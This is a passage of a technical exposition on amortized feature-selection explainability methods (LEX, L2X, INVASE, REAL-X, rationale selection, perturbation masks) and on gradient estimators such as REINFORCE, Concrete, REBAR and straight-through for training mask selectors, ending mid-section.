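The objective does not specify where the labels $y$ come from or whether the predictor's weights may change. *Explainability as statistical inference* distinguishes four regimes by these two choices, two in-situ and two post-hoc.

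| Regime | Source of the labels | Predictor | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | The data | Trained with the selector | The new model made up of selector and predictor |
| Fixed-predictor in-situ | The data | Fixed | The combination of the new selector and the old predictor |
| Self post-hoc | The predictor's own output on the full input | Fixed | The predictor |
| Surrogate post-hoc | The target model's output on the full input | A new one, trained with the selector | The target model, by way of an imitation |

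The difference is clearest when the target model is wrong. Suppose it calls the junco a chickadee. The in-situ regimes favour patches that support "junco", the label in the data, while the post-hoc regimes favour patches that support "chickadee", the model's prediction. A developer who wants to know why the model made the mistake needs a post-hoc regime, because in-situ training can produce an accurate and sensible map of the bird that has nothing to do with the error.

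*Explainability as statistical inference* warns against treating the map as an explanation of the predictor when the predictor is fixed and the labels come from the data. The selector learns which features to pass on so that the predictor gets the true label right, and it may hide a misleading background that the predictor would otherwise have used. The selector and predictor together can then be more accurate than the predictor alone, which is a good reason to use this regime when one is free to change the system. But the map describes the combined system and leaves out the background that misled the predictor on its own.

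In self post-hoc training, the target is the studied model's own output on the intact photograph, and the selector is trained to select patches from which the same model reproduces that output. Like occlusion and LIME, this method has the weakness of running the model on inputs unlike those in its training data.

Surrogate post-hoc training avoids this by fitting a second predictor to the target model's outputs on masked inputs. It requires only the target model's outputs, which suits a model that is available only through an interface. When those outputs are probabilities, training can use all of them instead of a single drawn label, and the bound for one input becomes

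$$\sum_{z}p_\gamma(z\mid x)\sum_{y}p_m(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z),$$

where $p_m$ is the target model. The resulting map identifies features from which a trained imitator can recover the target model's answer. The target model may have reached that answer from other features, for instance from the tail where the imitator uses the head. Jethani and colleagues group the methods that train selector and predictor together as joint amortized explanation methods, and the group includes both regimes with a trainable predictor.

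Papers often compare methods across these categories. The LEX models in *Explainability as statistical inference* are all in-situ. For images that pair a digit with an item of clothing, the selector and predictor were trained together. For photographs of faces, most versions used a predictor that was fully trained before the selector. The paper compares the LEX maps with LIME and Shapley-value maps of a separate, ordinary classifier. On the digit images, that classifier was 97% accurate, about the same as LEX, but two equally accurate networks can rely on different pixels. Some of the pixels outside the digit that count against LIME and the Shapley methods may therefore be ones the separate classifier did use.

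## Which attribution methods are special cases of the likelihood objective

*Explainability as statistical inference* argues that four older methods for training selectors all maximise a lower bound on the likelihood of some LEX model. L2X originally came from information theory, INVASE and REAL-X came from matching probability distributions, and rationale selection was meant to justify a text classifier's output with a short extract. The argument holds up against the original papers, but the published derivation contains slips that would mislead anyone who implemented a method from it. To place a method in the framework, one needs to know where its labels come from, how its selector draws masks, what limits the masks' size, what replaces the hidden features and how the predictor learns.

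### L2X: mutual information and k features

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, started from mutual information, which measures how much knowledge of one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a number $k$ chosen by the user, they wanted the $k$ features of each input that share the most information with the target model's output:

$$\max\ I(X_S;Y),\qquad I(X_S;Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_m(Y\mid X_S)}{p_m(Y)}\right],\qquad |S|=k.$$

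Here $p_m$ is the target model and $X_S$ holds the selected features. The denominator does not depend on the selection, so the task is to maximise the expected value of $\log p_m(Y\mid X_S)$. Chen and colleagues prove that, for each input $x$, the best selector picks the subset that minimises the expected value of $-\log p_m(Y\mid x_S)$, where $Y$ is drawn from the model's output distribution on the whole input. Given this subset, one can encode the model's answer in the fewest bits on average.

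A general model offers no way to compute $p_m(Y\mid x_S)$, its prediction from part of an input. L2X therefore trains a new network, the predictor $p_\theta$, which receives the input with zeros in place of the hidden features. Substituting another distribution for the true one lowers the expected log-probability by the KL divergence between them, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant:

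$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_z p_\gamma(z\mid x)\sum_y p_m(y\mid x)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x\odot z),$$

where $x\odot z$ multiplies each feature by its mask entry. This is already the Jensen bound for surrogate post-hoc training, with zero as the imputed constant and a limit on the mask's size instead of a penalty.

The same expression is thus a lower bound on both the mutual information and the LEX log-likelihood. The first bound is tight when the predictor matches the true conditional distribution. The second is tight when every mask the selector might draw for an input gives the label the same probability. Even with a perfect predictor, the expression could be far below the log-likelihood if the selector gives substantial probability to both a good mask and a bad one.

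The last line of this derivation in *Explainability as statistical inference* mistakenly takes the log of the average of $\log p_\theta$. Log-probabilities are never positive, so their average has no real logarithm. Deleting the inner logarithm gives the correct upper bound, the log of the average probability.

In practice, L2X fits the framework slightly less closely than the formula suggests. It samples one feature at a time, $k$ times, and merges duplicates, so it selects at most $k$ features. A selector that puts all its weight on one pixel would select only that pixel. Training also uses fractional masks that only approximate these draws. To produce an explanation, L2X ranks the features by the selector's weights and keeps the top $k$, whereas the importance map in LEX is the average mask.

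### INVASE: matching the full prediction at a price per feature

L2X imposes the same $k$ on every input. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, wanted subsets whose size could vary from one input to the next. Their ideal was the smallest subset that leaves the distribution of the label unchanged. Since few proper subsets meet that condition exactly, *INVASE* relaxes it to a KL divergence plus a penalty:

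$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\gamma(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(Y\mid x^{(z)})\big)+\lambda\|z\|_0\Big].$$

The masked input $x^{(z)}$ replaces each hidden feature with a symbol that no feature can take as a value, and $\|z\|_0$ is the number of 1s in the mask. As in Ellinson and colleagues' derivation, only the divergence term containing $-\log p(Y\mid x^{(z)})$ depends on the mask. Using a trained predictor for $p$ in that term turns the problem into the penalised Jensen bound with one independent selection probability per feature.

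INVASE also uses a third network, the baseline, which predicts the label from the whole input. The selector's loss contains the difference between the baseline's log-probability for the label and the predictor's. The baseline's term does not depend on the mask. As Jethani and colleagues point out, it does not change the objective for the selector or the predictor, but it does make the gradient estimates less noisy.

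*Explainability as statistical inference* describes INVASE as filling the hidden places with zeros and passing only the result to the predictor, but in the original formulation the predictor also receives the mask. The likelihood objective still applies, because it needs only some distribution $p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$, though the predictors can behave differently. Suppose the input is a white digit on a black background, where black has the value 0. Under zero imputation, hiding a black pixel leaves the image unchanged. Selecting that pixel therefore adds nothing to the likelihood, and any positive penalty on selected pixels removes it, even if the absence of ink there is what separates a 3 from an 8. A predictor that also receives the mask can distinguish a black pixel from a hidden one.

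*Explainability as statistical inference* is inconsistent about where INVASE gets its labels. Its overview table lists INVASE under surrogate post-hoc training, which takes labels from an existing model, but its derivation takes them from the data. The derivation agrees with the dissertation by INVASE's lead author, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine* (Yoon, 2020), where the caption to the method's diagram states that each network learns from "the real label". INVASE as published is therefore free in-situ. The confusion is understandable, since the dissertation's abstract describes estimating feature importance for a trained model's decision. Training INVASE on the outputs of a trained model would make it post-hoc without changing the formula, but a map from the published setup describes the new selector and predictor.

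### REAL-X: the same objective with a separately trained predictor

REAL-X, the method that Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps INVASE's penalised objective for the selector and removes the predictor from it. The predictor has its own task, which is to predict the label from inputs under random masks that show each feature with probability ½:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{B}(1/2)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x\odot z)\big].$$

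The selector's weights $\gamma$ do not appear here, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector picks. For the same reason, the order of training does not affect the optimum. One can alternate updates of the two networks, as Jethani and colleagues do, or fully train the predictor before the selector.

With the predictor fixed, the selector's objective in REAL-X is the penalised Jensen bound of a LEX model, so the reduction is valid for the selector. However, the selector and predictor do not jointly maximise that bound. Freezing the trained selector and training the predictor further on its masks would usually raise the bound, but REAL-X does not allow this step. The predictor's objective is also a Jensen bound, for a selector that outputs ½ for every feature of every input. REAL-X therefore maximises two LEX bounds one after the other, each with a different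 selector. Whether this makes it a special case of LEX depends partly on the definition, but in practice a low joint likelihood is not evidence that REAL-X has failed to train.

### Rationale selection: size and continuity in text

The oldest of the four methods did not begin with a likelihood at all. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted a text model to give a *rationale* for its output, meaning a few phrases that suffice to predict the target by themselves. Their main data were beer reviews with ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects, which they rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A "generator" (the selector) picks words, an "encoder" (the predictor) turns them into ratings, and the two networks together minimise the expected value of

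$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|.$$

The sum after $\lambda_1$ counts the selected words, and the sum after $\lambda_2$ counts the switches between selected and unselected words.

If we treat the encoder's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance ½ in each coordinate, the negative log-density equals the squared error plus a constant. The expected cost is then the negative of a penalised Jensen bound. Because the labels come from the data and both networks train together, the method is free in-situ LEX.

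The size of the penalties in units of log-likelihood depends on the chosen variance. Lei and colleagues report mean squared errors of about 0.009 for their neural encoders on full reviews. Under a normal distribution with that variance, one unit of squared error would correspond to about 56 units of log-likelihood, compared with one unit when the variance is ½. A $\lambda_1$ of 0.001 would then be a penalty of 0.056 units of log-likelihood per word. The same value of $\lambda$ can therefore impose very different penalties in regression and classification.

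*Explainability as statistical inference* gives the penalties in the rationale objective the wrong sign. The objective is meant to be maximised, but it adds $\lambda_1$ times the size of the selection and $\lambda_2$ times the number of switches between selected and unselected words. Implemented literally, it would reward the selector for showing every word and for breaking up phrases. Both terms should be subtracted, as they effectively are in the original, where Lei and colleagues minimise the total.

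There is also a mismatch that no change of sign repairs. LEX requires a regulariser that increases whenever a mask shows one more feature. The price of a word in a rationale depends on its neighbours, as one can see by counting switches before and after adding it:

| Neighbouring words | Price of adding the word |
|---|---|
| Both hidden | $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2$ |
| One shown, one hidden | $\lambda_1$ |
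| Both shown | $\lambda_1-2\lambda_2$ |

If $\lambda_2$ is more than half of $\lambda_1$, filling a one-word gap in a phrase lowers the total penalty. The generator will then include such a word even when it contributes nothing to the prediction, so its presence is not evidence that it mattered. The penalty in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* breaks the same requirement in a milder way, because it starts only beyond a set length and extra words below that length add no penalty. Jensen's inequality holds regardless of the penalty, so both methods still maximise a penalised likelihood bound, but neither guarantees that an uninformative feature will be left out.

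Lei and colleagues tried two generators. One selects each word independently given the text, as INVASE does with features. The other goes through the text in order, and the probability of selecting each word depends on the earlier selections. This sequential generator is also a LEX model, since the selector may define any distribution over masks, but its outputs are conditional probabilities, so producing an importance map requires averaging sampled masks. The sequential generator performed only slightly better than the independent one. On about a thousand reviews with annotated sentences, 96.3% of the words it selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared with 94.8% for the independent generator. Both selected around 13% of the words. An attention model, which weights words without a hard selection, reached 80.6%.

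With the corrections made, the four methods compare as follows.

| | L2X | INVASE | REAL-X | Rationale selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aim | Most mutual information from $k$ features | Smallest subset that preserves the label's distribution | The same, without signals in the mask | Short phrases that suffice to predict |
| Labels | Target model | Data | Data or target model | Data |
| Mask distribution | $k$ draws, duplicates merged | Independent | Independent | Independent or word by word |
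| Limit on size | At most $k$ features | $\lambda$ per feature | $\lambda$ per feature | $\lambda_1$ per word, $\lambda_2$ per switch |
| Hidden features | Zeros | Special symbol, with the mask as extra input | Fixed mask value | Words removed or padded |
| Predictor | Trained with the selector | Trained with the selector | Trained alone on random masks | Trained with the selector |

### Image masks, optimised one at a time or predicted

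Other methods search for masks without defining a probability distribution over them. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, optimise a separate mask for each photograph. In what they call the preservation game, the goal is the smallest region that keeps the classifier's score for a class $c$ high:

$$m^*=\arg\min_{m\in[0,1]^M}\ \lambda\|m\|_1-f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big).$$

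The function $\Phi$ degrades the photograph wherever the mask is low, by blurring it, adding noise or inserting a constant colour. In the nearest LEX model, which is self post-hoc, the classifier is fixed, its own prediction supplies the label, and the selector puts all its probability on one mask. For a single photograph, this model maximises $\log p(c\mid x,z)-\lambda\|z\|_0$.

The size penalties correspond, since $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries, which equals the number of 1s when every entry is 0 or 1. The masks differ because Fong and Vedaldi allow fractional entries. A value of 0.5 in their mask means that the pixel is half degraded, whereas in LEX it would mean that half of the sampled masks show the pixel in full.

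The prediction term differs as well. If $f_c$ is the class probability, Fong and Vedaldi's $\lambda$ is measured in units of probability, while the corresponding weight in LEX is in units of log-probability. A region that raises an unlikely class from 0.001 to 0.01 gains 0.009 in probability and 2.30 in log-likelihood. LEX therefore gives much more weight than their objective does to evidence for a class that stays improbable.

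Fixing the mask's area removes this discrepancy, because the mask of a given size with the highest probability also has the highest log-probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) maximises the model's response over masks of a fixed area, repeats the search for several areas, and keeps the smallest area whose response reaches a threshold. This is the per-image counterpart of LEX with exactly $k$ features. In one of its examples, a region covering about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture. This can happen because the classifier is fixed and the hidden part may contain evidence for other classes.

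Fong and Vedaldi's method also needs additions to produce readable masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists them: a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, a mask that starts at low resolution, and small random shifts of the image during optimisation. They guard against masks that exploit quirks of the classifier. The penalty on neighbouring differences has the same role for images as $\lambda_2$ has for text, and LEX could include it in the regulariser. The low resolution would become a restriction on the selector.

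Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, where the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal sharply lowers the score, has no counterpart in LEX. In the earlier junco example, the predicted probability is 0.95 with both the head and tail patches visible, 0.90 with one and 0.10 with neither. With a penalty of 0.1 per visible patch, preservation selects only one patch, for a net score of 0.80 against 0.75 for both. Deletion has to select both, because hiding only one barely changes the probability. Deletion is therefore better for users who want to see redundant evidence.

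In 2017, Dabkowski and Gal replaced this kind of search with a trained network, and Jethani and colleagues class their method as amortized. In LEX terms, the shared selector weights $\gamma$ replace the free mask for each photograph. The loss includes the negative log-probability of the class on the preserved region, which is the LEX prediction term for a fixed predictor, and penalties on the mask's area and roughness. Another term, from the deletion game, penalises any class probability that remains when only the rest of the picture is visible, and this term places the method outside the LEX objective. The mask is again continuous, so even the shared terms match exactly only when its entries are 0 or 1. Jethani and colleagues also criticise the method for running the original classifier on altered images, a weakness it shares with occlusion and LIME.

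### Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME as slopes

Gradients, LIME and Shapley values do not choose a mask, so they cannot maximise a likelihood over masks. LIME's least-squares fit is maximum likelihood for a linear model with normal noise, but the data are the target model's outputs on masked copies of one photograph. All three methods are still closely related to the selector's objective through the multilinear extension, a game theory construction that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972.

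Write $v(z)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$ for the log-likelihood of the label under mask $z$, and let $g_j$ be the probability of showing feature $j$, independently of the others. The expected log-likelihood is

$$F(g)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}^M}\;\prod_{j=1}^{M}g_j^{z_j}(1-g_j)^{1-z_j}\;v(z).$$

For a fixed predictor and a single input, this is the unpenalised Jensen bound. Suppose there are two features, and the log-likelihood is −2.3 with nothing shown, −0.7 with only feature 1, −0.9 with only feature 2 and −0.1 with both. Multiplying out gives

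$$F(g_1,g_2)=-2.3+1.6\,g_1+1.4\,g_2-0.8\,g_1g_2.$$

The last term is negative because the features overlap, so each is worth less when the other is visible. The slopes are $1.6-0.8g_2$ for feature 1 and $1.4-0.8g_1$ for feature 2.

At $g=(1,1)$, where both features are certain to be visible, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.6. These are the occlusion scores, because hiding feature 1 lowers the log-likelihood from −0.1 to −0.9 and hiding feature 2 lowers it to −0.7. With any number of features, the slope for feature $j$ when all the others are shown is its occlusion score, $v(U)-v(U\setminus\{j\})$.

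Shapley values average the slope along the diagonal, where all features have the same probability $t$ and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At a given $t$, the other visible features form the set $S$ with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{M-1-|S|}$. Integrating over $t$ yields

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_j}(t,\dots,t)\,dt=\sum_{S\subseteq U\setminus\{j\}}\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]\int_0^1t^{|S|}(1-t)^{M-1-|S|}\,dt,$$

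and the last integral equals $\frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}$, which is the weight in the Shapley formula. One can picture every feature arriving at a random time between 0 and 1. At time $t$ each of the others has arrived with probability $t$, and the order of arrival is completely random. In the example the average slopes are 1.2 and 1.0. They add up to 2.2, the whole rise from −2.3 to −0.1.

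LIME can be placed on the same diagonal. If its random masks show each patch independently with probability $t$ and all copies have equal weight, the mask entries are uncorrelated. With enough copies, the regression coefficient for patch $j$ is then the average of $v$ when the patch is visible minus its average when the patch is hidden, which is the slope of $F$ at $(t,\dots,t)$. If all masks are equally likely and LIME's weight shrinks by a factor $e^{-c}$ for each hidden patch, this is equivalent to drawing masks with $t=1/(1+e^{-c})$. At $c=2$, $t=0.88$ and the slopes in the example are about 0.90 and 0.70, close to occlusion. The correspondence is approximate if the weights depend on the mask in another way or the fit shrinks the coefficients.

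The identities require the same $v$ on both sides. Software for Shapley values often uses a probability or a raw class score as $v$, so its values will differ from slopes of the log-likelihood. The identities also apply to the Jensen bound rather than the exact LEX likelihood. For the exact likelihood, the slope where all features are visible is the *relative* fall in the label's probability, which is 0.55 for feature 1 and 0.45 for feature 2.

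A few methods combine an additive fit with a selector. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for classifiers, AIM, which trains three networks at once. An explainer outputs a weight for every pair of feature and class, a selector draws masks, and a predictor classifies the masked inputs. One part of the loss trains the explainer so that its weights, summed over the visible features, reproduce the target model's prediction on the masked input. This is LIME with a shared network and learned mask sampling. It isn't a LEX term, because its target changes with the mask, whereas LEX holds the label fixed. Another part trains the predictor to recover the target model's prediction on the intact input, which is the L2X bound with the model's top class as the label. The sparsity penalty applies to the explainer's weights,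 not the mask, so a mask that shows every feature would satisfy the L2X part. Vo and colleagues use that part to steer sampling towards informative masks and read the explanation from the weights.

Replacing the random masks by a continuous fade gives the gradient methods. Let $h(g)=\log p_\theta(y\mid g\odot x)$, so that $g_j=0.5$ halves the value of feature $j$ where $F$ would hide it in half of the draws. By the chain rule, the slope of $h$ at $g=(1,\dots,1)$ is

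$$x_j\,\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial x_j},$$

which is gradient × input. Its average along the diagonal is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

$F$ and $h$ agree at the corners, where every feature is fully present or absent, but they can differ everywhere else. Suppose both features have the value 1 in the input under study, and the log-likelihood at intermediate values is

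$$-2.3+1.6x_1+1.4x_2-0.8x_1^2x_2.$$

The four corner values are the same as before, so occlusion and Shapley values do not change. The gradient scores come out differently:

| | At full visibility | Averaged along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks ($F$) | Occlusion: 0.8 and 0.6 | Shapley values: 1.2 and 1.0 |
| Continuous fade ($h$) | Gradient × input: 0 and 0.6 | Integrated Gradients: 1.07 and 1.13 |

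Gradient × input assigns zero to feature 1, and Integrated Gradients ranks feature 2 first. If the last term were $x_1x_2$, without the square, the rows would be identical. They are identical whenever the log-likelihood is linear in each feature with the others held fixed. A deep network rarely meets this condition, and its behaviour on partly faded inputs may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones.

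### What the selector maximises instead

A selector with independent probabilities seeks the highest point of

$$F(g)-\lambda\sum_j g_j$$

instead of reporting a slope at a point that the method fixes in advance. At $\lambda=0.7$ the four masks in the two-feature example score −2.3 for nothing shown, −1.4 for feature 1, −1.6 for feature 2 and −1.5 for both, so the selector keeps feature 1 only. At $\lambda=0.5$ the mask with both features scores −1.1, ahead of −1.2 for feature 1, and both stay. The changeover comes at 0.6, which is what feature 2 adds once feature 1 is visible.

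Keeping every feature whose occlusion score or Shapley value exceeds $\lambda$ takes less computation than training a selector, but it does not always select the same features. In this example, thresholding the occlusion scores works at both values of $\lambda$. Thresholding the Shapley values fails at $\lambda = 0.7$, because 1.2 and 1.0 both exceed 0.7 and the rule keeps a feature that lowers the penalised log-likelihood. Both rules fail for the junco, where the head and tail each have an occlusion score of 0.05 and a Shapley value of 1.13, measured in log-likelihood. At a penalty of 0.5, the occlusion rule hides both patches, for a penalised log-likelihood of −2.30, and the Shapley rule shows both, for −1.05. Showing one patch gives −0.61, but no threshold can select just one because their scores are equal.

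A mask can be suboptimal even when showing or hiding any one feature would not improve it. At $\lambda=0.9$, showing only feature 2 scores −1.8, while showing only feature 1 scores −1.6. But starting from feature 2 alone, showing feature 1 as well would gain only 0.8, less than the 0.9 penalty, and hiding feature 2 would lose 1.4, more than the penalty it removes. Gradient ascent on the two selection probabilities reaches this worse mask if they start at 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.9 for feature 2.

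## Training a selector to make discrete choices

Gradient ascent on the selection probabilities requires the derivative of the objective with respect to each one. With 196 patches, there are too many possible masks to compute these derivatives exactly, so each training step estimates them from a few masks sampled from the selector. Backpropagation gives the gradient for the predictor's weights under any sampled mask, but the gradient for the selector's weights is harder to estimate because they affect the prediction only through which mask is sampled.

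### Why backpropagation stops at the mask

A program draws entry $z_j$ of a mask by taking a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 and setting $z_j=1$ if $u_j<\pi_j$ and $z_j=0$ otherwise. If $u_j=0.73$, raising $\pi_j$ from 0.40 to 0.41 leaves $z_j$ at 0 and the prediction unchanged. The derivative of $z_j$ with respect to $\pi_j$ is zero everywhere except at the jump at $\pi_j=0.73$, where it is undefined, so gradient descent gets no signal for adjusting $\pi_j$. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) describes the same obstacle for a draw among several categories.

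Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along the path from the loss to the weights, so the sampled mask's zero derivative prevents the predictor's gradient from reaching the selector. The penalty's gradient still reaches it, because the penalty doesn't depend on sampling and has slope $\lambda$ for every feature. Without a remedy, backpropagating through the sampling step would therefore train the selector to select no features.

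### REINFORCE and its baseline

The oldest remedy avoids differentiating the mask at all. Write $f(z)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$ for the log-probability of the label under mask $z$. The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-c)\,\nabla_\gamma\log p_\gamma(z\mid x)\big],$$

where $c$ is any number that does not depend on the drawn mask. Each step draws a mask, runs the predictor on it, and makes that mask more likely if $f(z)$ exceeds $c$ and less likely if it falls short. Reinforcement learning calls this a policy gradient, and some explainers from 2025 train this way. The estimate is unbiased, and the predictor need not be differentiable in its input.

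The earlier example with two equally likely masks shows why the number $c$, called the *baseline*, matters. The label has probability 0.9 under the good mask and 0.1 under the bad one, so the true slope with respect to the good mask's probability is $\log 0.9-\log 0.1=2.20$. With $c=0$, drawing the good mask gives an estimate of −0.21 and drawing the bad one gives 4.61. The average is correct, but half of the draws push the selector away from the good mask. This happens because log-probabilities are never positive, so every draw pushes the selector away from the mask drawn. With $c=-1.20$, the average of the two log-probabilities, both draws give exactly 2.20.

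INVASE's baseline is the log-probability that a third network, given the whole input, assigns to the label. If that network gives the label a probability of 0.95, the baseline is −0.05 and the two estimates become −0.11 and 4.50, hardly better than with no baseline. A good baseline estimates the log-probability under typical masks, but this network estimates it under the best ones. *Explainability as statistical inference* reports that the INVASE team acknowledged during peer review that their baseline had not improved the results.

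Even subtracting the exact average log-probability leaves a lot of noise in the slope estimates when there are many features. Suppose each of 196 patches adds 0.2 to the log-probability when visible, independently of the others, and every selection probability is ½. The true slope with respect to each patch's selection probability is 0.2. An estimate from a single mask also includes the random contributions of the other 195 patches, which give it a standard deviation of 2.8, or 14 times the slope. Averaging over 195 masks would reduce the standard error only to 0.2, the same size as the slope.

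Leave-one-out REINFORCE reduces the noise by drawing several masks for the same input and comparing each mask's score with a baseline computed from the scores of the others. *GradInf* (2026) derives this estimator and several others from a single scheme for pairing random draws. Pairing independent masks gives leave-one-out REINFORCE, and pairing masks built from opposite random numbers gives DisARM.

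### The Concrete relaxation

The second approach makes the draw differentiable by softening the jump. For a single feature, the *Concrete* or *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation replaces $z_j$ with

$$\tilde z_j=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j}+\log\frac{u_j}{1-u_j}\Big]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\tau>0$ is a *temperature*. The random number $u_j$ no longer depends on the selector's weights, so backpropagation can pass through $\tilde z_j$ to $\pi_j$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the soft value approaches the hard one. Rounding $\tilde z_j$ at ½ gives a correct draw of $z_j$ at any temperature.

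L2X uses the version for a choice among $M$ features with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$:

$$C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}},\qquad G_i=-\log(-\log u_i).$$

It draws $k$ such vectors, takes the largest value for each feature, and multiplies the input by the result. Chen and colleagues set $\tau=0.1$ and preferred this method to REINFORCE for its lower variance.

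Relaxing the discrete choice introduces bias, because training now optimises a model whose features can be partly visible. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this on a problem with one binary variable $b$ and the loss $(b-0.45)^2$. The best solution is always to choose $b=0$, for a loss of 0.2025. A relaxed variable can take values near 0.45, where the loss is almost zero, and training with the Concrete estimator settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1. A selector can similarly learn to keep a pixel half visible, even though the finished model must either show or hide it.

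Lowering the temperature $\tau$ reduces the bias because more of the soft values fall close to 0 or 1. When $\pi_j=½$, 80% of them lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at $\tau=1$, but only 11% do at $\tau=0.1$. However, at low temperatures the derivative of $\tilde z_j$ is close to zero on most draws and very large on a few, which increases the variance of the gradient estimate.

### REBAR

REBAR, the estimator that Tucker and colleagues proposed, keeps REINFORCE's unbiased estimate and uses the relaxation only to remove noise. Each step draws a relaxed mask $\tilde z$, rounds it to a hard mask $z$, and then draws a second relaxed mask $\tilde z'$ from those that round to the same $z$. The estimate is

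$$\hat g=\big[f(z)-\eta f(\tilde z')\big]\nabla_\gamma\log p_\gamma(z\mid x)+\eta\nabla_\gamma f(\tilde z)-\eta\nabla_\gamma f(\tilde z').$$

Because $\tilde z'$ is close to $z$, the difference in the bracket is usually small, which removes most of the noise. The last two terms add back, on average, what the bracket subtracts. The estimate is unbiased at every temperature and for every $\eta$, so training can adjust both to minimise the variance. According to Tucker and colleagues, each step takes twice as much computation as with the Concrete estimator.

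REAL-X uses REBAR with $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=1$. The general formula in the appendix by Jethani and colleagues is a better starting point for implementation than their version for REAL-X, which omits the logarithm from the last two terms. Without the logarithm, those terms would no longer offset the control variate in the bracket, and the estimate would be biased.

### Straight-through estimators

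Concrete and REBAR both run the predictor on partly visible features. This is possible when the hidden value is a constant, because the predictor can still take a pixel at half brightness as input. An imputation model that draws hidden pixels given the visible ones requires each pixel to be either visible or hidden. Hide&Seek avoids this requirement by blending each value with a random replacement, but the blended image may not resemble any in the data.

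A *straight-through* estimator uses the hard mask to compute the prediction and pretends, when computing derivatives, that the mask was soft. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which amounts to feeding the predictor

$$\tilde z+\mathrm{stopgrad}(z-\tilde z).$$

The stopgrad operator leaves a number unchanged but blocks differentiation through it, so the expression has the value of $z$ and the derivative of $\tilde z$. For a completed input with imputed values $\hat x_j$, the signal that reaches feature $j$ is $(x_j-\hat x_j)$ times the predictor's gradient at that feature.

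The straight-through estimator replaces the effect of showing a feature with a local slope, which can be badly wrong. In the earlier two-feature example with feature 2 visible, the log-likelihood as feature 1 fades in is $-0.9+1.6z_1-0.8z_1^2$. Showing feature 1 adds 0.8. The slope is 1.6 when the mask hides the feature and 0 when the mask shows it, so at $\pi_1=0.9$ the average straight-through estimate is 0.16. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, the exact gradient would drive $\pi_1$ to 1, but the straight-through gradient drives it to 0.69. An intermediate score in the finished map may therefore result from the estimator.

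*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the name "straight-through estimator" covers two different estimators. One treats the step from the selector's raw output to the mask as the identity when computing the gradient. The other also includes the derivative of the logistic function that turns the raw output into a probability $\pi_j$, which multiplies the gradient by $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$. At $\pi_j=0.99$, this makes the gradient about 100 times smaller. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which named the estimator, obtained better results without the extra factor.

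ReinMax, from 2023, tries to reduce the bias by averaging the slopes at the two ends of the jump. In the example this gives 0.8 at any $\pi_1$, which is exact because the curve is quadratic. However, ReinMax is noisier than straight-through. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) reports standard deviations of 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for straight-through on the same network, and proposes two variants that lower ReinMax's variance but add some bias. It tests the variants on autoencoders with small categorical codes, which are much easier to sample than a mask over hundreds of pixels.

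*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) trains a network similar to the selector to decide which feature to measure next. Although straight-through gradients are biased, the method uses them so that the predictor receives only masks of zeros and ones in training, as it will in use.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Masks the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
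| REINFORCE | None | High, lower with a good baseline | Hard |
| Concrete | Falls with the temperature | Low, rises as the temperature falls | Soft |
| REBAR | None | Lower than REINFORCE | Hard and soft |
| Straight-through | Present at any temperature | Low | Hard |
| ReinMax | Lower than straight-through | Higher than straight-through | Hard |

*Explainability as statistical inference* combines straight-through derivatives with either the Concrete estimator or REBAR whenever it uses random imputation. It rounds soft values at 0.5 when features are selected independently, and keeps the top $k$ when the number of selected features is fixed. With straight-through derivatives, REBAR is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because that guarantee requires true derivatives in the last two terms of its formula.

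### Several masks per step

All these estimators work for the Jensen bound, which needs one mask per step. Drawing $L$ masks and averaging their predictions before taking the logarithm gives the *importance-weighted bound*:

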